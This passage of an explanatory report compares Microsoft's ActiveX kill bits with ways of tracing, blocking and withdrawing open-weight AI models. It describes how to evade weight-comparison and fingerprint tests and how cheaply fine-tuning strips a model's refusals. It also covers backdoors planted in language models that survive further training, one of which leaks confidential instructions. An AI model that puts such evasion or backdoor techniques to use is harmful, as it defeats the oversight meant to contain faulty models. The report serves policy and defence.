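The simplest substitute for a CLSID is a hash of the weights file, which does not depend on the file's name. Hugging Face already compares hashes to avoid storing the same file twice. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,182,818 of 5,688,779 files on the site, about one in five, were exact duplicates. Many were popular models that users had re-uploaded unchanged. A blocklist of hashes would catch every such copy of a withdrawn model, with very little computation and almost no risk of blocking the wrong model.

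Changing one of a model's billions of weights gives the file a completely different hash, while the model behaves as before. Editing the descriptive text at the start of the file also changes the hash. Signatures discouraged such edits to ActiveX controls, but programs that run open-weight models generally don't require a signature.

A host could instead hash each tensor separately, a tensor being one block of a model's numbers, such as part of a layer. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing models, points out that when a hash covers the whole file, one changed byte hides everything two files still have in common. Separate hashes would reveal any layers that a fine-tune had left unchanged. To evade them, someone would have to change one number in every tensor, which a short script could do.

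### What each kind of derivative keeps

Most people who alter a model are not trying to hide it. In early 2025 Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, more than 99% of the language models there. The original file's hash would match almost none of them, but most derivatives keep much of the original model.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This changes nearly every weight, but only by rounding. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit version of the open-weight model Mistral-7B with the original. The two scored 0.998 on a scale where identical weights score 1 and unrelated weights score about 0.

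Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very little. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from those of three models fine-tuned from it, the differences clustered around zero. The differences from Mistral models of almost the same design were much larger. Fine-tuning mostly affected the least significant binary digits of each weight and rarely changed its sign.

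Some people publish only a small add-on file, called an adapter, which a program combines with the original weights when it runs the model. Adapters made up 388 of the 1,742 repositories that Wang and colleagues sampled. An adapter contains none of the original weights, so comparing it with the withdrawn model would reveal nothing. But it is useless without those weights, so a host could recognise the original file by its hash when loading the two together. The hash would no longer match if someone combined them permanently and published the result as a new model.

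Merging blends the weights of several models, often fine-tunes of the same original. The result is close to a weighted average, and Bin Adil and Aamir could work out the proportions afterwards. The creator of Monarch-7B had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and they estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29. They needed a list of possible parent models to do this. Somebody would also have to decide what share of a withdrawn model makes a merged one worth blocking.

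Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights has none of its teacher's, so comparing weights cannot connect the two. Many students start from a third model instead, and a weight comparison would then identify that model but not the teacher.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) scored most of these derivatives against their originals with a single test. They also included pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero.

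| Model compared with the original | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Adapter permanently combined | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30–70% | 0.937 |
| Distilled from fresh weights | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

These were very small language models, and the fine-tuning was a short extra round of training on the same kind of text. Heavier training lowers the score, as the same test showed on full-size models.

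### Comparing weights

A language model's layers contain thousands of small calculating elements called hidden units. Anyone can shuffle the units within a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. Developers fill a new model with random numbers before training, so the first unit in one model has no particular relation to the first unit in a separately trained one, but fine-tuning keeps the units in order.

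Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this. They take the same layer from two models and pair each unit in one with a similar unit in the other, using each unit once. They then measure how well the paired units' positions agree with a rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, r is 1. If the models are independent, the pairing is random and r is close to 0. A standard formula turns r into a p-value, the probability that independent models would agree this closely. The researchers then combine the p-values from all the layers.

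The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models built to the same design as Llama-7B. Fine-tunes of Llama 2 typically had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ when compared with the original, while independently trained models had unremarkable values such as 0.16 and 0.60. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

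The test's p-values are exact as long as the training method treated all hidden units alike, which standard methods do, so an investigator can choose the rate of false alarms in advance. But anyone can evade the test by shuffling the units before publishing a fine-tune.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second version of the test to deal with shuffling. In many models, two separate sets of weights feed each hidden unit, and a shuffle has to reorder both in the same way. The researchers pair the two models' units once using the first set and again using the second, then check whether the pairings agree. This version has no exact p-value, though its results behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models. It still recognised a fine-tune of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 layers with a newly trained substitute.

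Thakur and Khoury instead multiply the weights leading out of a block of the model by the weights leading into it, which cancels the effects of a shuffle. They then subtract a pattern that all trained models of this type share and compare what remains. Llama 2's official chat version scored 0.995 against the original. CodeLlama, which had far more additional training, scored 0.336, still far above seven independent models of the same design, which all scored below 0.001.

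Someone determined to evade detection could probably still succeed. In an experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury found that an attacker could lower a derivative's score to the detection threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance. Getting reliably below the threshold meant losing 12%. The losses might be quite different for a full-size model, but many people would accept a 1.5% loss to keep using a model that others were blocking.

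Neither team's test can tell whether one model is the parent, child or sibling of another. This matters if the withdrawn model is itself a fine-tune. Suppose someone publishes a dangerous fine-tune of Llama and the authorities want to find its descendants. Either test would also flag Llama itself and all of Llama's other fine-tunes, most of them harmless. Investigators would need release dates and other records to narrow the list.

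Checking a whole website this way is feasible. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical model, instead of about 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes per model. At that rate, a hundred computers could check 2.9 million repositories in roughly six weeks. On a small benchmark, the tool identified the correct parent of all 13 derivatives and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs.

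### Comparing outputs

If someone offers a derivative as an online service, outsiders can't examine its weights, but they can send it prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a group of unrelated control models, and record only the next token each model produces. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, they conclude it is a derivative. The controls are necessary because any two competent models will sometimes agree.

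With 3,000 prompts, the method found 80–90% of the derivatives in two collections totalling more than 600 models. Of the models it identified as derivatives, 90–95% were correctly identified. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also led to more mistakes, because the test began to pick up weaker similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. In the more varied collection, fewer than one in ten identifications were correct when the method used only four randomly chosen controls.

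Similar training data can cause one model to be mistaken for a copy of another. *TokenPrint* (2026), which fingerprints models by the words they are closest to producing, found that training on identical data made models alike even when different organisations had built them. The similarity between 4-bit copies and their originals was 0.82 to 0.85, but two different models could score as high as 0.81.

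A newer method, described in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), looks for mistakes that a suspect model shares with the original. It uses multiple-choice questions on which the original picks the same wrong option more than half the time when the options are reordered, while an unrelated model picks that option less than half the time. Good models tend to share correct answers, so an unusual error is better evidence of descent. Scholars trace the ancestry of manuscripts in much the same way. The suspect model answers 40 of these questions four times each, with the options in a different order each time, which takes about 38 seconds.

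They tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. With a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs, while the method of Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method because many of the suspect models received their questions inside a chat format, which can add instructions and changes how a model begins its answer. When every model received plain prompts, the best of the older methods found 81.6% and the new one 89.8%. But a real service would normally use a chat format, so the first result is more relevant.

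Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to defeat the test. Their questions come from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, and they acknowledge that someone could train a model to answer such questions differently. Keeping the questions private would make this harder.

### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also make a model identifiable by changing its weights before release so that it gives a particular reply to a secret prompt. Many methods do this through extra training, but *EditMF* (2025) describes a way to edit the weights directly, adding invented facts about nonexistent novels. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it for the main character of one of these novels. An unrelated model is unlikely to give the right name, so one correct answer is strong evidence that the suspect model derives from the original.

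A fingerprint revealed by a secret prompt is the closest equivalent to a CLSID, because the publisher assigns it and it travels with the weights. But further training can erase it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls persistence through fine-tuning a central challenge. Results are improving. In the experiments for *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), the fingerprints still worked after quantisation, and most models kept them after fine-tuning on either of two datasets. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) warns that an operator could also filter out strange-looking prompts. The secret prompt therefore has to resemble ordinary text.

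Microsoft could publish the CLSIDs of blocked controls without weakening the block, but a planted fingerprint is reliable only while the prompt that reveals it remains secret. If every host had a copy of the prompt, someone could extract it and train the model to give another answer. Planted fingerprints therefore suit an investigator's private tests better than a blocklist stored on millions of computers. They also can't identify models that developers have already released without them.

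### False alarms among two million models

Even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the models it flags when very few of the models it examines descend from the withdrawn one. Suppose, for illustration, that a website holds 2,000,000 models, of which 500 are descendants, and that a test finds 95% of those descendants.

| | 1% false alarms | 1 false alarm in 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Descendants found | 475 | 475 |
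| Unrelated models flagged | 19,995 | about 20 |
| Total flagged | 20,470 | about 495 |
| Share of flagged models that are descendants | 2.3% | 96% |

With a 1% false-alarm rate, blocking every flagged model would remove about 42 unrelated models for each real descendant, and 25 descendants would still go unblocked.

Published benchmarks are too small to show that a test achieves the lower rate. Zhang and colleagues had 672 unrelated pairs, so a single mistake would be a rate of about one in 700. Bin Adil and Aamir found no mistakes in 107 pairs, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 by testing alone would take about 300,000 independent comparisons without a false alarm.

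Zhu and colleagues' exact p-values can avoid this problem for models of the same design, because the low rate of false matches follows from the mathematics. An investigator could run a quick test first and then compare the weights of the 20,470 models it flagged. The weight comparison should remove most of the false matches, since two models that answer alike because of similar training data still have unrelated weights. It would miss descendants whose publishers had shuffled the units, so the investigator would need the more robust version of the comparison for those.

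A high similarity score may not settle a dispute over whether one model was derived from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative, and the group's published analysis disappeared from the internet. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their own score as the only basis for enforcement, and recommend checking it against licences, development records and other technical evidence.

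### Which faults survive further training

A descendant of a withdrawn model may no longer have the fault that led to the withdrawal. Much of the recent evidence comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later triggers with a particular kind of input.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model trained to reveal its confidential instructions whenever the input reached a certain length. After researchers fine-tuned it to sort news articles by subject, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one without the backdoor, so testing it only on sorting would not have revealed the problem.

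*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that simple backdoors weaken as users continue training a model, and describes a much more durable one. This backdoor's training pushes the weights in the same direction as ordinary tasks do, so later training is less likely to undo it. It remained more than 99% effective through several rounds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Many planted fingerprints use the same mechanism as backdoors, so techniques that make one last may well make the other last too.

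Safety training can also leave a lasting trace. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a fingerprint from the internal patterns associated with refusing harmful requests, and uses it to match all 76 derivatives tested to the correct one of six model families. The derivatives may not still refuse the same requests, however. One model in Zhang and colleagues' collection is an "abliterated" version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, meaning that someone has deliberately removed its tendency to refuse. A derivative can therefore be more dangerous than its parent, even when nobody has reason to withdraw the parent.

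Models that share no weights can also have the same fault. A student model may learn harmful behaviour from a withdrawn teacher, and two developers may train on the same corrupted data, much as many ActiveX controls shared the ATL fault.

A test of whether one model descends from another is therefore better for choosing which models to examine than which to block. Nikolić and colleagues describe a similar use, in which an organisation finds a problem in one model during an audit, looks for others derived from it, and then revokes, retrains or strengthens them. Investigators who know what triggers the fault can check each descendant with a few prompts. Otherwise, ancestry may be their only warning, because a faulty descendant may pass every ordinary test.

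## Stopping downloaded weights from running

No single company controls the programs that run downloaded AI models, but somebody could check for withdrawn models in five places:

| Place | Who controls it | What it checks today | How a user could avoid a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | A company such as Hugging Face | Its own content rules and malware scans | Keep an existing copy or download one elsewhere |
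| Download program | Its developers, often the hub | Whether the hub still offers the files | Copy the files another way |
| Inference program | Its developers, and anyone who edits open-source code | Usually only whether it can read the files | Edit the program, or use another one |
| Rented cloud machine | The cloud company | Usually the customer's account, not the model | Rent elsewhere or buy a computer |
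| Chip | The manufacturer | Nothing about which model it runs | Use a chip without the check |

No generally accepted list of withdrawn models exists for any of them to consult.

### Removing a model from a hub

Hugging Face can disable a model's page, and developers can delete their own models. In June 2022, the company disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive message board. Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malicious code and shows a warning beside suspicious ones, but users can ignore it.

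Moderators first have to find the models. Casper and colleagues note that hubs can struggle to identify and remove models that break their content rules, because they host so many models of so many designs. Tests that show which model another was derived from could narrow the search. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that the main obstacle to using such tests will probably be building them into the hubs.

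Removing a model from a hub delists it but leaves downloaded copies in place. Microsoft's researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models, on 15 April 2024 and took it down within about a day. They explained on X that they had accidentally skipped required toxicity testing and would release the models again after finishing it. Other people had already downloaded the weights and soon reuploaded them to Hugging Face, which the models' licence allowed. Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, so the hub had little reason to look for the copies.

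Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio in November 2025 was narrower still. Gemma is a family of open-weight Google models, and AI Studio is a website where people can try Google's models. US Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google replied that it had never intended consumers to use Gemma for factual questions, and that developers could still use it through the API. The removal was a reasonable way to keep casual users away from a model meant for developers, but it did not affect downloaded copies.

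Removing a model early can still be worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute points out that stopping downloads slows a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner, though users have to choose to switch.

### What a model signature proves

Signing a model does not make it easier to withdraw. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing standard published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. As with Authenticode, the publisher signs hashes of the files, but one signature covers every file in the model. The publisher stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.

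A valid signature shows that the model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. A withdrawn model would still pass this check, as faulty ActiveX controls did.

Maruseac and colleagues do not mention revocation, and neither do the instructions for the accompanying software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). By default, the software uses Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate linked to the signer's email address or other online identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signature remains valid after the certificate expires. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. A publisher can search the log for signatures someone else made in its name, but cannot use it to cancel one of its own.

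The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves users to decide which publishers to trust. If a publisher makes a false claim about a model, users can stop trusting that publisher. Withdrawing a single model this way would also cast doubt on everything else the publisher had signed. Microsoft had the same objection to revoking its own certificate in 2002.

The coalition's design could be extended to cover withdrawal. It lets anyone publish signed claims about a model, such as its score on a test, so a developer could use one to announce that it had withdrawn a particular version. The host would have to fetch the latest claims from a trusted source before loading a model. It could not rely on claims supplied with the model, because anyone passing on the files could leave out the withdrawal notice.

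Few publishers could use such a system yet. According to the coalition, NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which made NGC the first major hub to do so. IBM signs some of its open-weight Granite models. But anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a signed model has to sign the new version, and a host that refused unsigned models would refuse most of those on Hugging Face. Signatures are more practical for a company that wants to allow only models from a few publishers.

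### Checks in the program that runs the model

An inference program could check a model each time it loads the weights, much as Internet Explorer checked a control. This would affect copies that people downloaded before the withdrawal or obtained from another website. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends verifying signatures just before the program reads the weights into memory.

Today users normally have to start the signature check themselves. IBM tells Granite users to install the signing software and run a command that includes the identity IBM used to sign the model. OpenSSF intended people to check signatures when they upload a model to a hub, deploy it or build another model from it. Google (2025) described a better arrangement, in which the software for training and running models would verify signatures automatically, but presented it as an ideal.

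Users could easily avoid even an automatic check. Several popular inference programs, including llama.cpp and vLLM, are open source, so a user could delete the check or keep an older version without it. A download program that contacts the hub whenever it loads a model could also check whether the developer has withdrawn that model, but Hugging Face's own library has an offline mode that stops it from contacting the hub.

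A revocation list in inference programs would work much better against faults that harm the user than against deliberate misuse. The kill bit protected a computer's owner from other people's web pages, so the owner rarely had a reason to remove it. Similarly, a company using a model with a hidden backdoor would probably welcome a warning and a block. But someone who wants a model because it helps them attack others has a strong reason to bypass the list.

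### Rented machines and chips

The largest models need hardware that few people own, so many users depend on a cloud company. If the company offers a model as a ready-made service, it can withdraw the model from all its customers. But if it only rents out machines, the customers choose the software and may run models the company doesn't know about.

A cloud company could search the machines it rents out for files whose hashes match those of withdrawn models. Many customers would not accept having their files inspected, and any customer could defeat the search by encrypting or slightly altering the weights. Checking customers' identities may be more practical, at least for those who rent enough hardware to run the most dangerous models.

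People who use a model through somebody else's service can't see which weights produced an answer. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif points out that Sigstore's signatures cover stored files and not a model's output. Sharif proposes signing each answer to link it to a particular version of the model. Customers could then refuse answers from a withdrawn version, provided the service signed them honestly.

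A licence can forbid some uses of a model, but it is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. Several researchers have therefore proposed making the hardware enforce restrictions.

Hardware locking is a proposal to tie a model to specific secure chips, which would run it only after confirming that somebody had approved it for that hardware. If the approval had to be renewed, the developer could withdraw the model by refusing to renew it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether hardware locking could be useful even for trial releases, and expect it to suit niche applications at best. It requires specialised hardware that many developers could not afford, and an approval system that could keep up with constant changes to open-weight models.

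In 2024, James Petrie proposed a different kind of licence, which would control the use of a chip whatever model it was running. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) would allow only a limited amount of computing before the owner needed a new licence from a regulator. The regulator could refuse a new licence to an owner who kept running a withdrawn model, but would first have to find out.

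If a developer had already released weights in an ordinary form, neither proposal would stop people from running them on ordinary chips, which would take years to replace.

### How many copies would keep running

A rough calculation can show how much a revocation list might achieve. Suppose a developer adds a model to the list, and hosts that follow the list stop running their copies after an average of τ days. If c is the share of copies on those hosts, the share of all copies still running after t days is:

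share still running = 1 − c(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The formula assumes that each copy on a host that follows the list has the same chance of stopping on any given day. These illustrative figures use an average delay of 10 days:

| Days after withdrawal | Still running if c = 0.9 | Still running if c = 0.3 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 43% | 81% |
| 30 | 14% | 71% |
| 90 | 10% | 70% |

The part in brackets, 1 − e^(−t/τ), is the share of copies on these hosts that have stopped. It approaches 1 over time, so the share of all copies still running falls towards 1 − c. These remaining copies are on hosts that never follow the list, so waiting longer or sending the list faster will not stop them. With c at 0.3, cutting the average delay from 10 days to one would reduce the share still running after 30 days only from about 71% to 70%.

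The real result could be worse, because the formula leaves out new copies and treats c as fixed, even though people can switch to a program that ignores the list. It also counts every copy equally, although the people who ignore the list may well cause most of the harm. A House Homeland Security Committee report on Chinese AI models (2026) describes break-ins that autumn at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such an attacker would be unlikely to choose software that checks for withdrawn models.

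### Removing a model that a business uses

Businesses may need months to stop using a model even when they are willing. The House report, which the chairmen of two committees published jointly in November 2026, examined the use of Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen feared a repeat of the government's experience with the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove their equipment from American networks.

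In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article about the investigation for The Record, Smalley (2026) wrote that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The foreword to the investigation's report uses similar terms, but about foreign technology that is already deeply embedded, and its examples are Huawei and ZTE. It gives a shorter estimate for products derived from AI models, which "can take months of work" to replace.

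According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately. The company had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run.

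Delays like these would leave far more copies running than estimated above. If the average delay were 90 days instead of 10, about 74% of copies would still be running after 30 days, even with c at 0.9. Companies would therefore need a temporary measure, such as switching off the affected feature, while they replaced the model.

They would also need to know that they were using it. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Cursor's customers could not have found Moonshot's model by searching their own computers for its weights. The chairmen recommended an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components in an AI product, and a standard for recording where models come from. Such records would probably speed up a withdrawal more than a blocklist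 alone, because a company could look up which of its products were affected.

### Why people want weights they can keep

Companies had good reasons to adopt these models, which the House report acknowledges are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. Airbnb uses a fine-tuned model to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, so even a small saving on each would matter.

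Open weights also let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission. Casper and colleagues mention independent safety research on DeepSeek R1, which was close to the most advanced models at the time. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel add that startups, schools and governments can use tools that would otherwise be unavailable to them. Some of these users might not have been able to afford a hosted model of similar quality.

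Some users also benefit because nobody can withdraw weights they have downloaded. When Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost the model for nearly three weeks. A business running downloaded weights on its own machines could have kept using them. If every inference program had to enforce a revocation list, that business would depend on whoever controlled the list, and a mistaken entry could stop its work.

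### Safeguards that survive further training

If developers can't reliably withdraw open weights, they have more reason to make a model safe before releasing it. Filters supplied with the model offer little protection against misuse because users can switch them off. The safeguard has to be in the weights and survive further training by someone trying to remove it.

Most safeguards do not survive much further training. Researchers often measure their resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that people could undo even the best safety training and "unlearning" methods within dozens of steps. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge a model has already acquired. Developers of new defences often report much better results, but in other researchers' tests the strongest resisted only several hundred steps.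 Those that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford removed material relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data, so that the model learned little about the subject. The Institute reports that this type of filtering can be more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. According to Casper and colleagues, the model withstood thousands of steps of such fine-tuning.

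The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. That is a small price for a large developer. But there are several reasons to doubt that filtering would work as well for every danger:

- The model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers. Many AI systems can now search for such documents themselves.
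- Another team found one form of filtering ineffective when they tested it on OpenAI's gpt-oss.
- Removing a whole scientific field from the training data seems to have a lasting effect, but removing abusive language does not.
- Some harmful skills are hard to separate from useful ones. A model that knows enough to defend a computer network also knows a good deal about attacking one.

Casper and colleagues also question how much protection a safeguard provides if removing it takes thousands of training steps, because that much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data may be the greater obstacle, especially in fields where dangerous details are hard to obtain.

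Removing a model's refusals costs less than restoring missing knowledge. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu originally refused about 95% of harmful requests. Testers reduced this to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The refusals were an important safeguard because the model could autonomously build complete tools for exploiting software flaws. A developer that relies on refusals should assume that somebody will soon publish a version without them.

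Developers could measure this risk by trying to remove their own safeguards before release. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks, and concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests.

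### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can delay releasing a model's weights so that it can still withdraw the model if problems appear. It might first offer the model to a few testers, then to the public as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. Until it publishes the weights, it can restrict or replace the model for everyone. Even a short trial would have given the WizardLM-2 team time to notice the missing toxicity test.

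A trial won't reveal everything, because users can't change a hosted model as freely as downloaded weights. The developer would have to test the effects of hostile fine-tuning separately. Casper and colleagues suggest letting customers fine-tune the model through the hosted service during the trial, with few restrictions on training data, so that the developer can see how people might misuse it.

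Giving the weights only to approved people is riskier, because any of them can pass the files on. Meta released its first Llama model to selected researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had leaked the weights online. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the weights of some future models might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, but acknowledge that this would need careful new design.

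Developers could also release some of a model's layers and keep the rest on their own servers. Users would need both parts to run the model, so the developer could withdraw it by switching off the server's part. Running a language model this way would be slow, since the user's computer would have to contact the server for every token. Users could also reconstruct the withheld part if it were small. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily do this with small models, but nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent it.

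Encryption might offer similar control. A developer could release encrypted weights that worked only on inputs the developer had encrypted, then withdraw the model by no longer encrypting inputs. Current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, while many popular models have billions. Users could not run the whole model independently with either method, so neither is an open-weight release in the usual sense. Developers could use either method to try out a release before publishing the weights.

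*Beyond the Binary* proposes tying how openly a model is released to its risk, with stricter conditions for more capable models. China may be moving in the same direction. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach that would let developers release basic capabilities freely, require a security review for the most advanced ones and keep the most sensitive models inside the country.

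## Tightening default settings after an incident

A stricter default setting, unlike a blocklist, applies to every item of a certain kind. It therefore protects against faults nobody has found yet, but it also blocks many harmless uses. Microsoft needed both for ActiveX. It kept adding kill bits and also changed Internet Explorer, and much later Office, to run fewer controls automatically.

### Internet Explorer and Office, 2004 to 2025

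Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, made it harder to install a control by accident. Earlier versions of Internet Explorer opened a dialog box when a page needed a missing control. The service pack replaced the dialog with the Information Bar, a strip above the page that users could click or ignore (Andersen and Abella, 2004). By default, the browser also blocked controls that were unsigned or had invalid signatures. Controls from publishers the user had marked as trusted still installed without a prompt, so attackers could reinstall an old control signed by one of them.

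Microsoft had planned to switch each new restriction on or off for all websites at once. After feedback from customers, some of whom relied on internal web applications, it allowed separate settings for each security zone, such as the public internet or a company's own network. Public websites had to adapt, and Microsoft warned in *IE in XP SP2 (Part 3)* that some would break because security took precedence over compatibility.

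The service pack did little about controls already on the computer. Internet Explorer 7, released in 2006, disabled most of them until the user chose to run them. In *IE7 Security in Brief*, Microsoft explained that many Windows controls were available to web pages although their developers had never intended this. Running a control was to become "the exception, not the rule". The file-compression program WinZip had installed such a control for a time. According to Microsoft's *Controlling ActiveX in Internet Explorer*, an attacker could exploit it in Internet Explorer 6 as soon as the user visited a malicious page.

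About 60 controls, including Adobe Flash, were on a pre-approved list and ran without a prompt. According to Cohen and Franco, controls that someone had used before upgrading also stayed enabled, as did those they downloaded through the new browser, and the restriction did not apply to company networks or trusted sites. These exemptions spared people many prompts but left them exposed to any faults in the controls they already used.

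Developers could add their own controls to the pre-approved list by writing the CLSID into the registry. By doing so, they certified that they had followed Microsoft's security guidance and knew of no vulnerability in the control. Microsoft could remove a control if it proved dangerous. Cohen and Franco advised developers to consider this carefully, since a flaw in a pre-approved control would put even people who never used it at risk.

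Internet Explorer 8 began asking the user before running an ActiveX control on any site other than the one that had installed it. Developers could already restrict a control to their own site with a template from Microsoft, but most had not done so. Pre-approved controls still ran on every site. Internet Explorer 9 added a filter that blocked all controls except on sites the user exempted, but the filter was off by default, so it protected only people who knew to turn it on.

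In 2014 Microsoft went back to using a list, but with milder restrictions than the kill bit imposed. During 2013, attacks on Java had made up between 84.6% and 98.5% of monthly detections of exploit kits, which are ready-made packages of attacks. Many of the flaws probably had fixes that users had not installed. Microsoft's *Internet Explorer begins blocking out-of-date ActiveX controls* (2014) explained that the browser would download a list of outdated versions and regularly check it for changes. When a page tried to load one of them, the user could update the control or click "Run this time". Unlike the kill bit, the list could block an old version of a control without blocking a new one with the same CLSID.

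Microsoft announced the feature less than a week before blocking was due to begin on 12 August, then postponed the blocking until 9 September after customers objected. One reader, who evidently worked in a large organisation, complained that there was no time to test and expected to rush out a setting that disabled the feature. Too little notice can therefore leave people with less protection than a delay would. Microsoft later added its Silverlight media player to the list. It typically gave a month's warning of additions, according to *Blocked out-of-date ActiveX controls*. A month is a long time if attackers are already using a flaw, so the kill bit was still necessary for emergencies.

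Until April 2025, Office still asked users whether to enable ActiveX controls in documents. Patel (2025) pointed out in *ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365* that attackers could exploit this by persuading someone to click. The Windows versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio now disable all controls by default, and some controls appear only as still images. Users can restore the old prompt in the settings unless an administrator has locked them. A customer replied to the announcement by asking how to find out where their organisation used ActiveX. Microsoft had provided a logging feature for this in 2014.

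### One attack on three versions of the browser

The July 2009 attacks on the Microsoft Video control show what the stricter defaults could do, because people were using three versions of Internet Explorer at the time. Microsoft's *Internet Explorer's ActiveX Security Mitigations in Use*, written by Eric Lawrence the day after the kill bits went out, compares them:

| Version | Protection without the kill bit |
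|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 6 | None |
| Internet Explorer 7 | Disabled the control by default; on Windows Vista, also limited what a successful attack could install |
| Internet Explorer 8 | The same, plus permission for each site and, on most recent versions of Windows, a block on running code from memory meant for data |

Internet Explorer 7 had this default in 2006, about two years before anyone reported the flaw to Microsoft. The default didn't require anyone to know that the Video control was faulty, or even installed. Internet Explorer 6 users depended entirely on a list that Microsoft had not yet updated when the attacks began.

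Lawrence was encouraging people to upgrade, and he based his comparison on how the features worked, not on counts of infected computers. A user of version 7 could still click to run the control. The default also would not have blocked a faulty control that was among the 60 or so pre-approved ones. Microsoft sent the kill bits to users of all three versions, and Lawrence asked those users to set more kill bits for a second group of faulty controls, from Office.

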